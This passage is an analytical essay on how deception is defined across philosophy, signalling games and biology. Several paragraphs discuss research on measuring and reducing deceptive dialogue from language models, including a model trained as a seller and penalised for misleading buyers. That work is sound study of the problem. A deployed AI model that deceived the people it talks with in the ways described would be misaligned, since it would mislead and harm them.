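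Regret uses the prior as its baseline, whereas damage compares one message with another. Skyrms's condition that the sender gains at the receiver's expense uses a third baseline, what the receiver would have got if he had known the truth. The table shows how much worse off single messages in the car market leave the buyer by each of these three measures.

| Car and message | L | What the buyer does | Compared with the other word (damage) | Compared with the prior (regret) | Compared with knowing the truth (Skyrms) |
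|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, "sound" | 0.5 | buys, loses 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Faulty, "sound" | 1.5 | buys, loses 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Faulty, "sound" | 3 | walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, "sound" | 3 | walks away | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the buyer would have bought the car even if the seller had said nothing, because a faulty one costs him so little. Her lie causes no regret, so she counts as neutral, although the truth would have saved him 0.5. Under a definition based on regret, a lie isn't deceptive if it only keeps someone from avoiding a mistake he was already going to make. In the last row, the seller of a sound car told the truth but couldn't persuade the buyer. He missed a gain of 1, but that wasn't her fault. She isn't a deceiver by Skyrms's full definition, because what she said moved him towards the truth and she lost the sale.

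The formula averages over everything the speaker might have said in the true state. If the seller in the first case calls her faulty car sound half the time and faulty the other half, the buyer loses 0.25 on average, whereas he would have lost 0.5 by acting on his prior. Her regret score is therefore −0.25, and she counts as altruistic despite lying half the time.

### Comparing regret with people's judgments

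In Abdulhai and colleagues' account, the listener's reward can depend on how accurate his beliefs are as well as on how well his decision turns out. They tested both kinds of reward in a study where 50 participants rated the deceptiveness of short exchanges from 1 to 5. Each participant rated ten exchanges in each of three situations (the house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between colleagues), for a total of 1,500 ratings. Task regret measures the loss from worse decisions, and belief regret measures the loss of accuracy. The table shows how closely each of these, and a regression combining them, correlated with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The last column gives the ratings of GPT-4, a language model.

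| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Abdulhai and colleagues reasonably conclude that people consider both beliefs and outcomes, but the evidence is stronger for beliefs. Belief regret correlated better with people's ratings than task regret did in every situation, and adding task regret improved the correlation by only 0.03 in the house sale. Some improvement was to be expected anyway, because the regression used whichever weights fitted best. The correlation of 0.37 in the nutrition case also leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

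Their later work drops outcomes from the measure. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues propose "belief misalignment". This is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end of a conversation than at the start, divided by the number of things the speaker said. They compared it with other measures on 60 conversations that 20 people had rated. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements. *Deception in Dialogue*, a retitled version of the paper, keeps the same measure.

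The runner-up, at 0.738, is called "deceptive regret", but it isn't the regret of the 2024 paper. It measures how far the listener's beliefs moved from one turn to the next, in any direction, so a speaker who corrects someone's errors gets a high score. Such a measure came surprisingly close to the top score. With only 60 conversations, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and large changes of belief in these conversations may have been mostly for the worse.

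Belief misalignment has the problems of any comparison with the prior, plus another that comes from summing over separate facts. In one of the test scenarios, a house is small but has a garage. Suppose a buyer gives each of these facts probability 1/2 and then believes a seller who says the house is big and has a garage. The buyer's error about the size grows by 1/2 and his error about the garage shrinks by 1/2, so his belief misalignment is 0. But if he needs a big house and has no car, the seller has misled him about the only fact that matters to him. Abdulhai and colleagues raised a similar question in 2024 when they asked whether a speaker deceives someone whose beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points relevant to his reward.

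A measure like this is useful in training, despite its faults as a definition. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small language model to play the seller and penalized it for belief misalignment. Its average misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. It also earned a lower reward on the sales task, 0.40 compared with 0.53.

### White lies

Deception doesn't always harm the receiver, which is one reason to keep harm out of the definition. If a guest tells his host that an awful dinner was delicious, and she believes him and has a happier evening, almost anyone would say he has deceived her, but she is no worse off. A doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis is a more serious example, and Sobel adds the case of someone who deceives a person to stop him from doing something self-destructive.

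Abdulhai and colleagues reply that regret can handle white lies if one chooses the listener's reward carefully. A guest who tells a white lie is neutral or even altruistic if the reward is for good outcomes, and deceptive if it is for accurate beliefs. This works, but if an inaccurate belief is itself a loss, every deception is harmful by definition. Requiring harm then adds nothing, and the test becomes one of accuracy with the prior as its baseline.

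Sobel's result about strong deception shows how special white lies have to be. When there are only two states, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive, so it can't improve the decision of anyone who chooses well by his own lights. A kind deception must therefore depend on something else:

- The receiver cares about what he believes, and not only about what he does. The patient suffers from knowing the diagnosis.
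- The sender judges the receiver's decisions by a standard that isn't his. A smoker who knows the risk exactly may decide to go on smoking, and a doctor who doubles the figure overrides that decision.
- There are several states, and one error happens to prevent another, as with the buyer who saves the cost of an engine warranty.

It is debatable whether an exaggeration that persuades a smoker to quit harms him. He will probably live longer, but by his own preferences he has made a worse choice. A definition of deception based on harm would first have to settle whose view of his interests counts. A definition based on beliefs can call the exaggeration deceptive without settling that question.

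Experimental evidence suggests that many people dislike deceiving others, apart from its consequences. Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025), in *Deception Aversion*, estimate that 30 per cent of their participants were averse to deceiving, and many lied to avoid deceiving someone. But the beliefs concerned a state that affected payoffs, so the result doesn't directly show how people feel about deception that harms nobody.

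### Fair arrangements that contain deception

White lies deceive without harming the receiver. Martínez raises the opposite objection, describing an arrangement that is fair to both sides overall, even though individual signals mislead and harm the receiver.

In the mating game's halfway compromise, land females identify themselves 30 per cent of the time and amphibious females 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise both send a shared signal, and the male responds by going to the beach. When an amphibious female sends the shared signal, the male's probability for her true kind falls from 1/3 to 0.3, which is misinformation by Skyrms's test. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of the 10 he would have got if he had known her kind. She benefits at his expense, so her signal is deceptive by Skyrms's full definition.

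Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation. He treats the sender and receiver as joint managers of a channel that turns states into actions, much as engineers design a code for two users with different needs. He thinks we should judge the whole channel, because a single signal is only a means to it. The halfway channel was designed to be even-handed, and both sides do much better with it than without any signals. Without them, the male would always choose the water and average 6.7 instead of 9.3, while the females would average 4 instead of 7.3.

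Adding a condition about harm doesn't remove the problem, because the male loses by the shared signal when the female is amphibious. He is damaged under Sobel's definition, since the signal that identifies amphibious females would have brought him 10. He is also harmed if harm is measured by regret, because he would have chosen the water on his prior and got 10, whereas he averages 9.4 with an amphibious female who follows the arrangement. He gains only when his payoff is averaged over all three kinds of female.

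But an arrangement can be fair and still include deception. The car buyer at L = 1 gains 0.25 per car by listening to sellers, yet 25 of them still deceive him. Poker players agree to a game that is fair to all of them, and they bluff each other throughout it. Martínez says he doesn't dispute Skyrms's definition of deception. He objects to describing the exchange as manipulation, or as one-sided. That objection is convincing, but it doesn't affect the claim that a particular signal deceives the male.

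The essay *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* defends judging signals one at a time. It distinguishes messages designed to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from messages designed to control what someone else decides. In its example, a public health agency facing a mask shortage during a pandemic advises the public against buying masks, because panic-buying would leave fewer for doctors. The agency may have done the right thing if one looks only at which actions follow from which states of the world, but it still gave a misleading answer to people who wanted to know whether masks would protect them.

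One reader replies that the agency would lose its credibility, and with it much of its influence over what people do the next time. Another points out that deceivers depend on most speakers using a language in ways that reliably help those who take it at face value. Listeners who can't tell honest speakers from deceivers must either put up with being misled or trust everyone less, like the buyer who stops buying when a seventeenth seller starts to lie. If they trust everyone less, they lose much of the value of what honest speakers tell them.

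## Intention, benefit and function

An honest mistake can leave a listener further from the truth than a lie does. Suppose half of all cars are sound, and a mechanic honestly reports the result of a test that is right nine times out of ten. If the test wrongly passes a faulty car, a rational buyer who hears her report becomes 90 per cent confident that the car is sound. The liars in the original car market leave their buyers only two-thirds confident. The mechanic's buyer is worse off by any measure of accuracy, yet nobody would say that she deceived him.

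The comparative test alone doesn't clear her of deception, since the word "faulty" would have left him 90 per cent confident of the truth. One could clear her by treating the instrument's reading as the state, because she reported the reading accurately. But this doesn't clear Steffi, whose remark about the "Lewis" talk left Paul expecting C. S. Lewis. By the comparative test, Steffi deceived Paul because he would have got it right if she had said "David Lewis", even though she hadn't noticed that the name was ambiguous.

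Some philosophers accept that people can deceive by accident. Alfred Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, and was wrong. Mele points out that "deceived" just means "mistaken" in "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", and that the Oxford English Dictionary gives the active verb a matching sense. In that sense, he says, he deceived his son. Vladimir Krstić objects in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* that this equates "deceive" with "cause to believe what is false". Miscalculating also causes false beliefs, but it isn't deception. Mele could reply that he claims only that the word has this sense, but we would still need a way to distinguish what a liar does from what Mele did.

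There are three main proposals. They look at what the sender intends, what she gains and what her behaviour is for.

### Intending to deceive

The traditional definition requires that the deceiver intends to cause the belief and thinks it false. These two conditions exclude different accidents. The first excludes Steffi's, because she never intended Paul to expect a talk on C. S. Lewis. Mele did intend his son to believe that the keys were on the desk, and that belief was false. Only the second condition excludes his case, because he believed it too. It excludes the mechanic's case for the same reason.

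Thomas Carson weakens the second half, so that the deceiver only has to lack the belief that what she conveys is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples that support him. In the first, Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. In the second, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a real but reclusive rabbit lives. Evelyn sees the fake one and phones Alyce to say she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce can't tell which rabbit Evelyn is looking at, so she doesn't believe that Evelyn is wrong, yet she seems to have deceived Evelyn.

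A defender of the traditional definition could say that Michael deceived Gertrude only about how much he knew. That seems too lenient on Michael, who nearly got her killed. Carson's version also covers people who make confident claims without checking them and often have no belief about whether those claims are true.

Animals are a bigger problem for both versions. A predatory firefly that copies a mating flash presumably has no intentions about what the male believes. Keeping the intention condition for people and using a separate definition for animals would still leave some cases in between. Artiga and Paternotte describe Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie. Afterwards he limped only when Nikkie was around. It is hard to know whether Yeroen intended Nikkie to think he was still injured, and until we know, a definition that depends on intention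 leaves the case undecided.

Self-deception causes a different kind of trouble. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, sets out two paradoxes that arise if people deceive themselves in the way they deceive others:

- The self-deceiver has to make herself believe something because she believes it is false, which means holding both beliefs at once.
- She has to know her plan in order to carry it out, but she can't know it if the plan is to work.

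In one example, Maria has plenty of evidence that her husband Arnold, a film star, is having an affair. He has put a password on his phone and exchanges what look like love signals with a co-star. Maria explains the evidence away without planning to fool herself. She reasons that he has a password because he leaves the phone on set, and that the signals are only flirting.

Mele and others conclude that people like Maria deceive themselves unintentionally. Krstić objects that this makes self-deception a kind of accident, which the intention condition was supposed to exclude. Another answer divides the mind into parts, one of which deceives another, but then no single agent deceives itself. Or self-deception may not be deception, just as a sea horse isn't a horse. If so, the paradoxes are no objection to the intention condition, though Maria's case remains unexplained.

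### What the sender gains

Skyrms's definition relies on benefit instead of intention. If misleading signals benefit the sender, natural selection or learning will keep them in use, so the receivers' mistakes are not accidental. He compares the sender's payoff with what she would have got from an informed receiver.

Fallis and Lewis agree that benefit is what matters but argue that this is the wrong comparison. They show this with a version of the mating game that has only two kinds of female, in equal numbers. The table gives the payoffs, with the female's first.

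| Female | On dry land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females use three signals: "land", "amphibious" and a grunt. A land female says "land" three-quarters of the time and grunts a quarter of the time. An amphibious female says "land" three-eighths of the time, says "amphibious" three-eighths of the time and grunts a quarter of the time. A male who hears "land" therefore gives probability 2/3 to a land female. He chooses dry land, which brings him 6.7 on average, over the beach, which brings him 6. If he hears "amphibious", he is certain that she is amphibious and chooses the water. If he hears a grunt, he learns nothing about her kind, because both kinds grunt equally often, and he chooses the beach.

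An amphibious female who says "land" misleads the male, since his probability for the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3. She gets 4 instead of the 0 she would have got if he had known her kind, and he gets 0 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition this is deception. But if she had grunted, she would have got 12 without misleading anyone. Amphibious females average 4.5 across the three signals, so "land" gives them less than average and selection would make it rarer. Fallis and Lewis conclude that she could be saying it merely by accident.

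Whether it is an accident depends partly on what females did before. They average about 8.3 under the present arrangement. If they had previously always revealed their kind, they would have averaged 6, so the change would have benefited them and their lies might well be deceptive. If they had previously only grunted, they would have averaged 12, and the change would have been a mistake. Skyrms's comparison gives the same result in both cases.

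Skyrms's definition can also miss cases of deception. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, there are three kinds of female but only two signals, and neither signal tells the male that a female is amphibious. An amphibious female would get a payoff of 10 if he knew what she was. Because he doesn't, she gets 5 by saying "land" and 2 by sending the other signal, so amphibious females say "land" more and more often. When they say it two-sevenths of the time, a male who hears it from one of them assigns a probability of 2/9 to her being amphibious, down from 1/3. Fallis and Lewis reasonably call this deception, because selection is spreading a misleading signal. Skyrms's definition excludes it because the female gets less than she would from a male who knew the truth.

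Their correction works well for fireflies, but people sometimes tell lies that leave them worse off. Suppose a seller falsely says that an old car has a new engine, and the buyer, a collector who wanted the original one, believes her and pays less. She would have made more money by saying nothing, but his false belief was no accident, because she intended him to believe her. Fallis and Lewis admit that their framework may not capture human deception in which the sender gains nothing. They answer that people usually mislead others because it benefits them, which is true but shows only that benefit is a typical motive.

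Some deceivers don't hope to gain anything. Artiga and Paternotte cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which a fair number of participants told a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. They also describe a spiteful gossip who spreads a damaging falsehood at some risk to his own reputation. Fallis and Lewis widen "benefit" to include benefit to an animal's genes, which covers a bird that misleads others to save its relatives. But this does little to account for someone who lies out of kindness to a stranger.

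### Behaviour whose function is to mislead

Artiga and Paternotte replace benefit with function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is its function. In their account, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it does so, whether or not anyone gains or loses.

Defining deception by function excludes honest mistakes. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and lets the callers get at the food. A monkey that mistakes something harmless for a predator makes the same call and misinforms the others just as badly. But monkeys have alarm calls because the calls have warned of real predators often enough, so the mistaken call doesn't have the function of misinforming anyone.

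The two calls may sound exactly alike, so we can give them different functions only if we treat calling near contested food as a separate behaviour with its own history. That is plausible if such calls have regularly benefited the caller, but whether they count as deceptive then depends on how we classify the calls.

Functions can also come from intentions, as a screwdriver's does. A lie has the function its speaker gives it, so the account covers people as well as animals. It also covers devices, such as the software Volkswagen's engineers built to make dirty engines look clean. The makers of the mechanic's instrument built it to inform, so it does not deceive anyone when it malfunctions. Deceptive things need not be signals. For example, some passion flowers have growths that look like butterfly eggs, and butterflies avoid plants that already seem to have eggs.

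Artiga and Paternotte at first left open what counts as misinformation. If it meant raising the probability of any false state, as Skyrms proposed, a signal could count as deceptive when it is vague only because the sender has too few signals. In their later paper, on mimicry, they therefore require that the deceiver cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. For example, a stick insect copies a twig, and a liar copies what an honest speaker would say.

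*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* develops the account with four conditions:

1. The behaviour has some result, usually a useful one.
2. It produces this result by misleading.
3. Its function is to mislead.
4. Partly because it has this function, it helps to mislead someone.

Only the third and fourth are needed for deception. The first two explain why the behaviour exists. A western hog-nosed snake benefits from playing dead because predators leave it alone. If it also fools a passing deer, it gains nothing but has still deceived the deer.

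A confidence trick shows why the result must be distinguished from the function. A swindler writes that your distant uncle has left you a fortune, and asks for a transfer fee. If you see through the story but pay out of pity, he gets his money without deceiving you. He can also deceive you and gain nothing, if you believe the story but have no money to send.

Krstić takes his theory of function from the philosopher Justin Garson, who holds that a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it multiply or outlast its rivals. Synapses don't reproduce, but the brain keeps some and loses others, so they can acquire functions too. A habit can also acquire a function within a person's lifetime if it survives because it works.

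This gives a natural account of Maria. Her habit of explaining evidence away spares her distress by misleading her. If that is why the habit persists, she has deceived herself without a secret plan, but not by accident. Krstić thinks even crayfish might deceive themselves. Some have large claws with little muscle inside, and they escalate fights as if they didn't know how weak they were. He allows that they may only be bluffing.

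Any account of this kind makes deception depend on the past. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes some animals misuse an existing signal. The first victims go wrong in exactly the way later victims will, but Artiga and Paternotte compare this to a collective error, since the signal's misleading effect isn't yet the reason it has spread. The first misleading signal of a new kind is often an accident, and on such an account its victims aren't deceived, because signals of that kind count as deceptive only once selection has favoured them for misleading others.

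### People who deceive without meaning to

The predatory firefly attracts prey by flashing, but she doesn't flash in order to mislead. Krstić argues that people are often in a similar position, knowing what their behaviour gets them but not that it works by misleading. He calls such people deceptive, and reserves "deceitful" for those who intend to mislead.

One of Krstić's examples is an academic who has spent years looking for a job and has lost faith in his research. He follows the common advice not to be himself at interviews and plays a calm, confident scholar. His aim is to get the job. An obvious objection is that he must know the committee will get a false impression. Someone who foresees and accepts a side effect is often said to intend it indirectly, like a man who bombs a bus to kill his wife, knowing the other passengers will die. Krstić replies that some candidates don't realise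 what they are doing. That may be so, but then the example depends on an unusually unreflective candidate.

Krstić's second example is a middle-aged television host who wears make-up to look younger because he thinks the job demands it. To explain how the host differs from Mele, Krstić borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A man flips a switch to turn on the light, which illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler. The false belief of Mele's son is like the prowler's alarm, an effect unconnected with Mele's reason for speaking. The viewers' false belief about the host's age is like the illumination, because to look younger is to give that impression.

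But viewers know that people on television wear make-up. If they allow for it, as local employers allow for inflated marks, they form no false belief about his age, so the example works only for viewers who don't allow for it.

The most convincing case, at least as regards intention, comes from Renaissance Venice. Women there used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils because people considered large pupils beautiful. Modern research has found that people's pupils widen when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating, and that men are most attracted to women with large pupils. One explanation for the attraction is that large pupils suggest arousal. The women couldn't have known this, so they didn't intend to suggest arousal, even indirectly.

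But the men didn't know it either. Their attraction may have been an automatic response that involved no belief about arousal, or even a change in how likely they thought it was. In that case the belladonna worked without misleading anyone. Garson's theory raises another problem. It says that a thing's function is the first in the chain of effects that explains it, so the heart's function is to beat, not to circulate blood. Belladonna first widens the pupils and misleads only later, if at all, so on this theory misleading isn't its function. One could instead start the chain at showing the widened pupils to a man, but then the verdict depends on where one starts.

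Krstić considers the objection that his argument is circular because he uses these cases to support his theory and his theory to classify the cases. He answers that other accounts of animal deception, including Skyrms's, classify them the same way. This shows that the cases resemble animal deception, but it won't persuade someone who thinks human deception requires intention, since that person already rejects those accounts for people.

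His view has a surprising consequence that seems right. Someone may be excessively kind at the start of a relationship while sincerely wanting a partner who loves them as they are. They intend not to mislead anyone, but it is no accident if their partner later feels tricked.

### Undermining, misusing and exploiting a signal

Three other proposals concern how a misleading signal relates to the signal's ordinary use. Godfrey-Smith's is that deceptive uses of a signal would undermine it if they became common. This proposal faces Fallis and Lewis's counterexamples from the mating game, and it also has trouble with accidents. If monkeys kept mistaking bushes for leopards, the others would soon stop responding to alarm calls, so honest mistakes would undermine the signal just as deceptive calls would.

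Gregory McWhirter suggests that a deceiver misuses a signal by using it differently from the average sender, to her own advantage and at the receiver's expense. The receiver responds as he would to the average sender, so the unusual use misleads him. This account fits the case of a man who says "I love you" to everyone in a community where people normally mean it.

The objection is that whether a seller misuses a word depends on how other sellers use it. Suppose each seller in the car market handles many cars, half of them sound, and lies about half of her faulty ones by calling them "sound". All the sellers use the word in the same way, so none of them misuses it. Now suppose that half the sellers lie about every faulty car and the other half never lie. When a habitual liar calls a car "sound", the claim is true only half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time across the market,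 so the liars misuse the word. The number of lies is the same in both cases, and a buyer who can't tell the sellers apart forms the same beliefs.

Misuse doesn't always mislead the receiver, either. Fallis and Lewis describe a signal that normally moves a receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). One sender uses it only in the first two states, so when she sends it, the probabilities should become (1/2, 1/2, 0). If she sends it in the first state, she misuses it by McWhirter's definition, but the receiver's beliefs still become more accurate.

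Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, proposes that deceivers exploit a response that exists for another reason. A signal is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- It makes the receiver behave in a way that pays in some other situation, and that payoff is why he responds as he does.
- It raises the probability, from his standpoint, of that other situation.
- Sending it is part of a regular strategy, which selection has maintained partly because of his response.

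The predatory firefly meets all three conditions. Males fly down to a flash because flying down to real mates has benefited them in the past, whereas flying down to a predator never has. The predator's flash therefore counts as deceptive even after males have adjusted to predators, the case that Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test couldn't capture.

Birch doesn't require the receiver to lose anything, and gives a real example of a bird that seems to deceive its young for their own good. Adult pied babblers in the Kalahari make a purring call when they feed their young, who learn by the age of about 14 days to associate it with food. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food. The young approach, expecting a meal, and so move away from the predator. The call may even be altruistic if it sometimes draws the predator's attention to the caller.

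Birch defines deception by the behaviour it produces, so on his definition a signal that changes only beliefs can't be deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte point out that deception can succeed without changing what the victim does. The car buyer who stands to lose 3 on a faulty car walks away whatever the seller says, so on Birch's definition the seller's lie doesn't deceive him.

Birch's definition also conflicts with both Fallis and Lewis's account and the comparative test on the original mating game. When an amphibious female says "land", the male takes her to the beach because she might be amphibious. If he were sure she lived on land, he would choose dry land. His response therefore exists partly because it benefits him when the female is amphibious, so she hasn't exploited him in Birch's sense, even though she has misled him. Birch might accept these results, because he treats biological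 deception as a technical term that should help biologists find similar cases and needn't match ordinary usage.

### Reading intention from behaviour

People disagree about whether artificial agents have beliefs or intentions at all. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) keep Carson's definition of deception but infer beliefs and intentions from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of which facts and decisions influence which others, together with the probabilities and each agent's payoffs. One can use it to work out what an agent would have done if something had been different.

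Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only she knows which. She either defends or retreats, and her opponent then decides whether to attack. He gets a payoff of 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. She gets 2 if he doesn't attack, plus 1 if she defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium she always defends, and he attacks only if she retreats.

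Ward and colleagues say that an agent believes something if he acts as though he knew it was true, and would have acted differently if he had known it was false. When a weak signaller defends, her opponent leaves her alone, as he would if he knew she was strong. He would have attacked if he had known she was weak, so by this definition he believes she is strong. She intends to influence his decision if that was her reason for defending. The test is what she would do if the effect were already guaranteed. If he were never going to attack, she would retreat and get 3 instead of 2, so she defends in order to stop him attacking.

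She deceives him about a claim if:

1. she intends to bring about his decision
2. he believes the claim, and it is false
3. she doesn't believe it.

A weak signaller who defends meets all three conditions. She meets the third because she would defend whether she was strong or weak, so her behaviour shows no belief that she is strong.

The definition excludes accidents. Suppose a submarine crew honestly signals the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and another crew gets the position wrong. This isn't deception, because the first crew didn't intend that outcome. A tennis umpire who sees correctly 99 per cent of the time also isn't deceiving anyone by calling a ball in when it was out, as long as the umpire believes the call.

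In the war game, the opponent assigns a probability of 0.9 to her being strong both before and after she defends, because she defends whether she is strong or weak. Under a test that compares his beliefs with the prior, nothing she does would count as misleading. Under the comparative test, as in Ward and colleagues' account, she deceives him when she is weak, since retreating would have made him suspicious enough to attack.

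Ward and colleagues infer belief from behaviour, so what an agent counts as believing depends on what is at stake. After hearing that a car is "sound", a rational buyer who would lose 1 if it were faulty buys it, so he counts as believing that it is sound. A buyer who would lose 3 doesn't buy it, so he counts as believing that it is faulty, even though he thinks it is probably sound. The same lie can therefore deceive the first buyer but not the second, which is the result that made harm a poor test of deception. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise, and that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

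The second condition is also too weak. Ward and colleagues explain it as requiring that the target is caused to have a false belief, but as written it requires only that he has one. Suppose a buyer has convinced himself that a car has a new engine and wouldn't buy it otherwise. The seller knows the engine is old but has no idea that he thinks it is new, and she persuades him with a low price. She intends him to buy the car, and he has a false belief that she doesn't share. By the written conditions she has deceived him, though she did nothing to cause or sustain his mistake.

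The first condition requires the deceiver to intend to bring about the target's decision, but not to intend to mislead the target. The academic who plays a confident scholar wants the committee to hire him. If they do so because they wrongly think he is confident, he has deceived them by this definition, even if it never occurred to him that he was giving a false impression. Krstić uses this case to argue that deceivers needn't intend to deceive. The definition comes from Carson, who thinks they must, but it counts this case as deception, as Krstić does.
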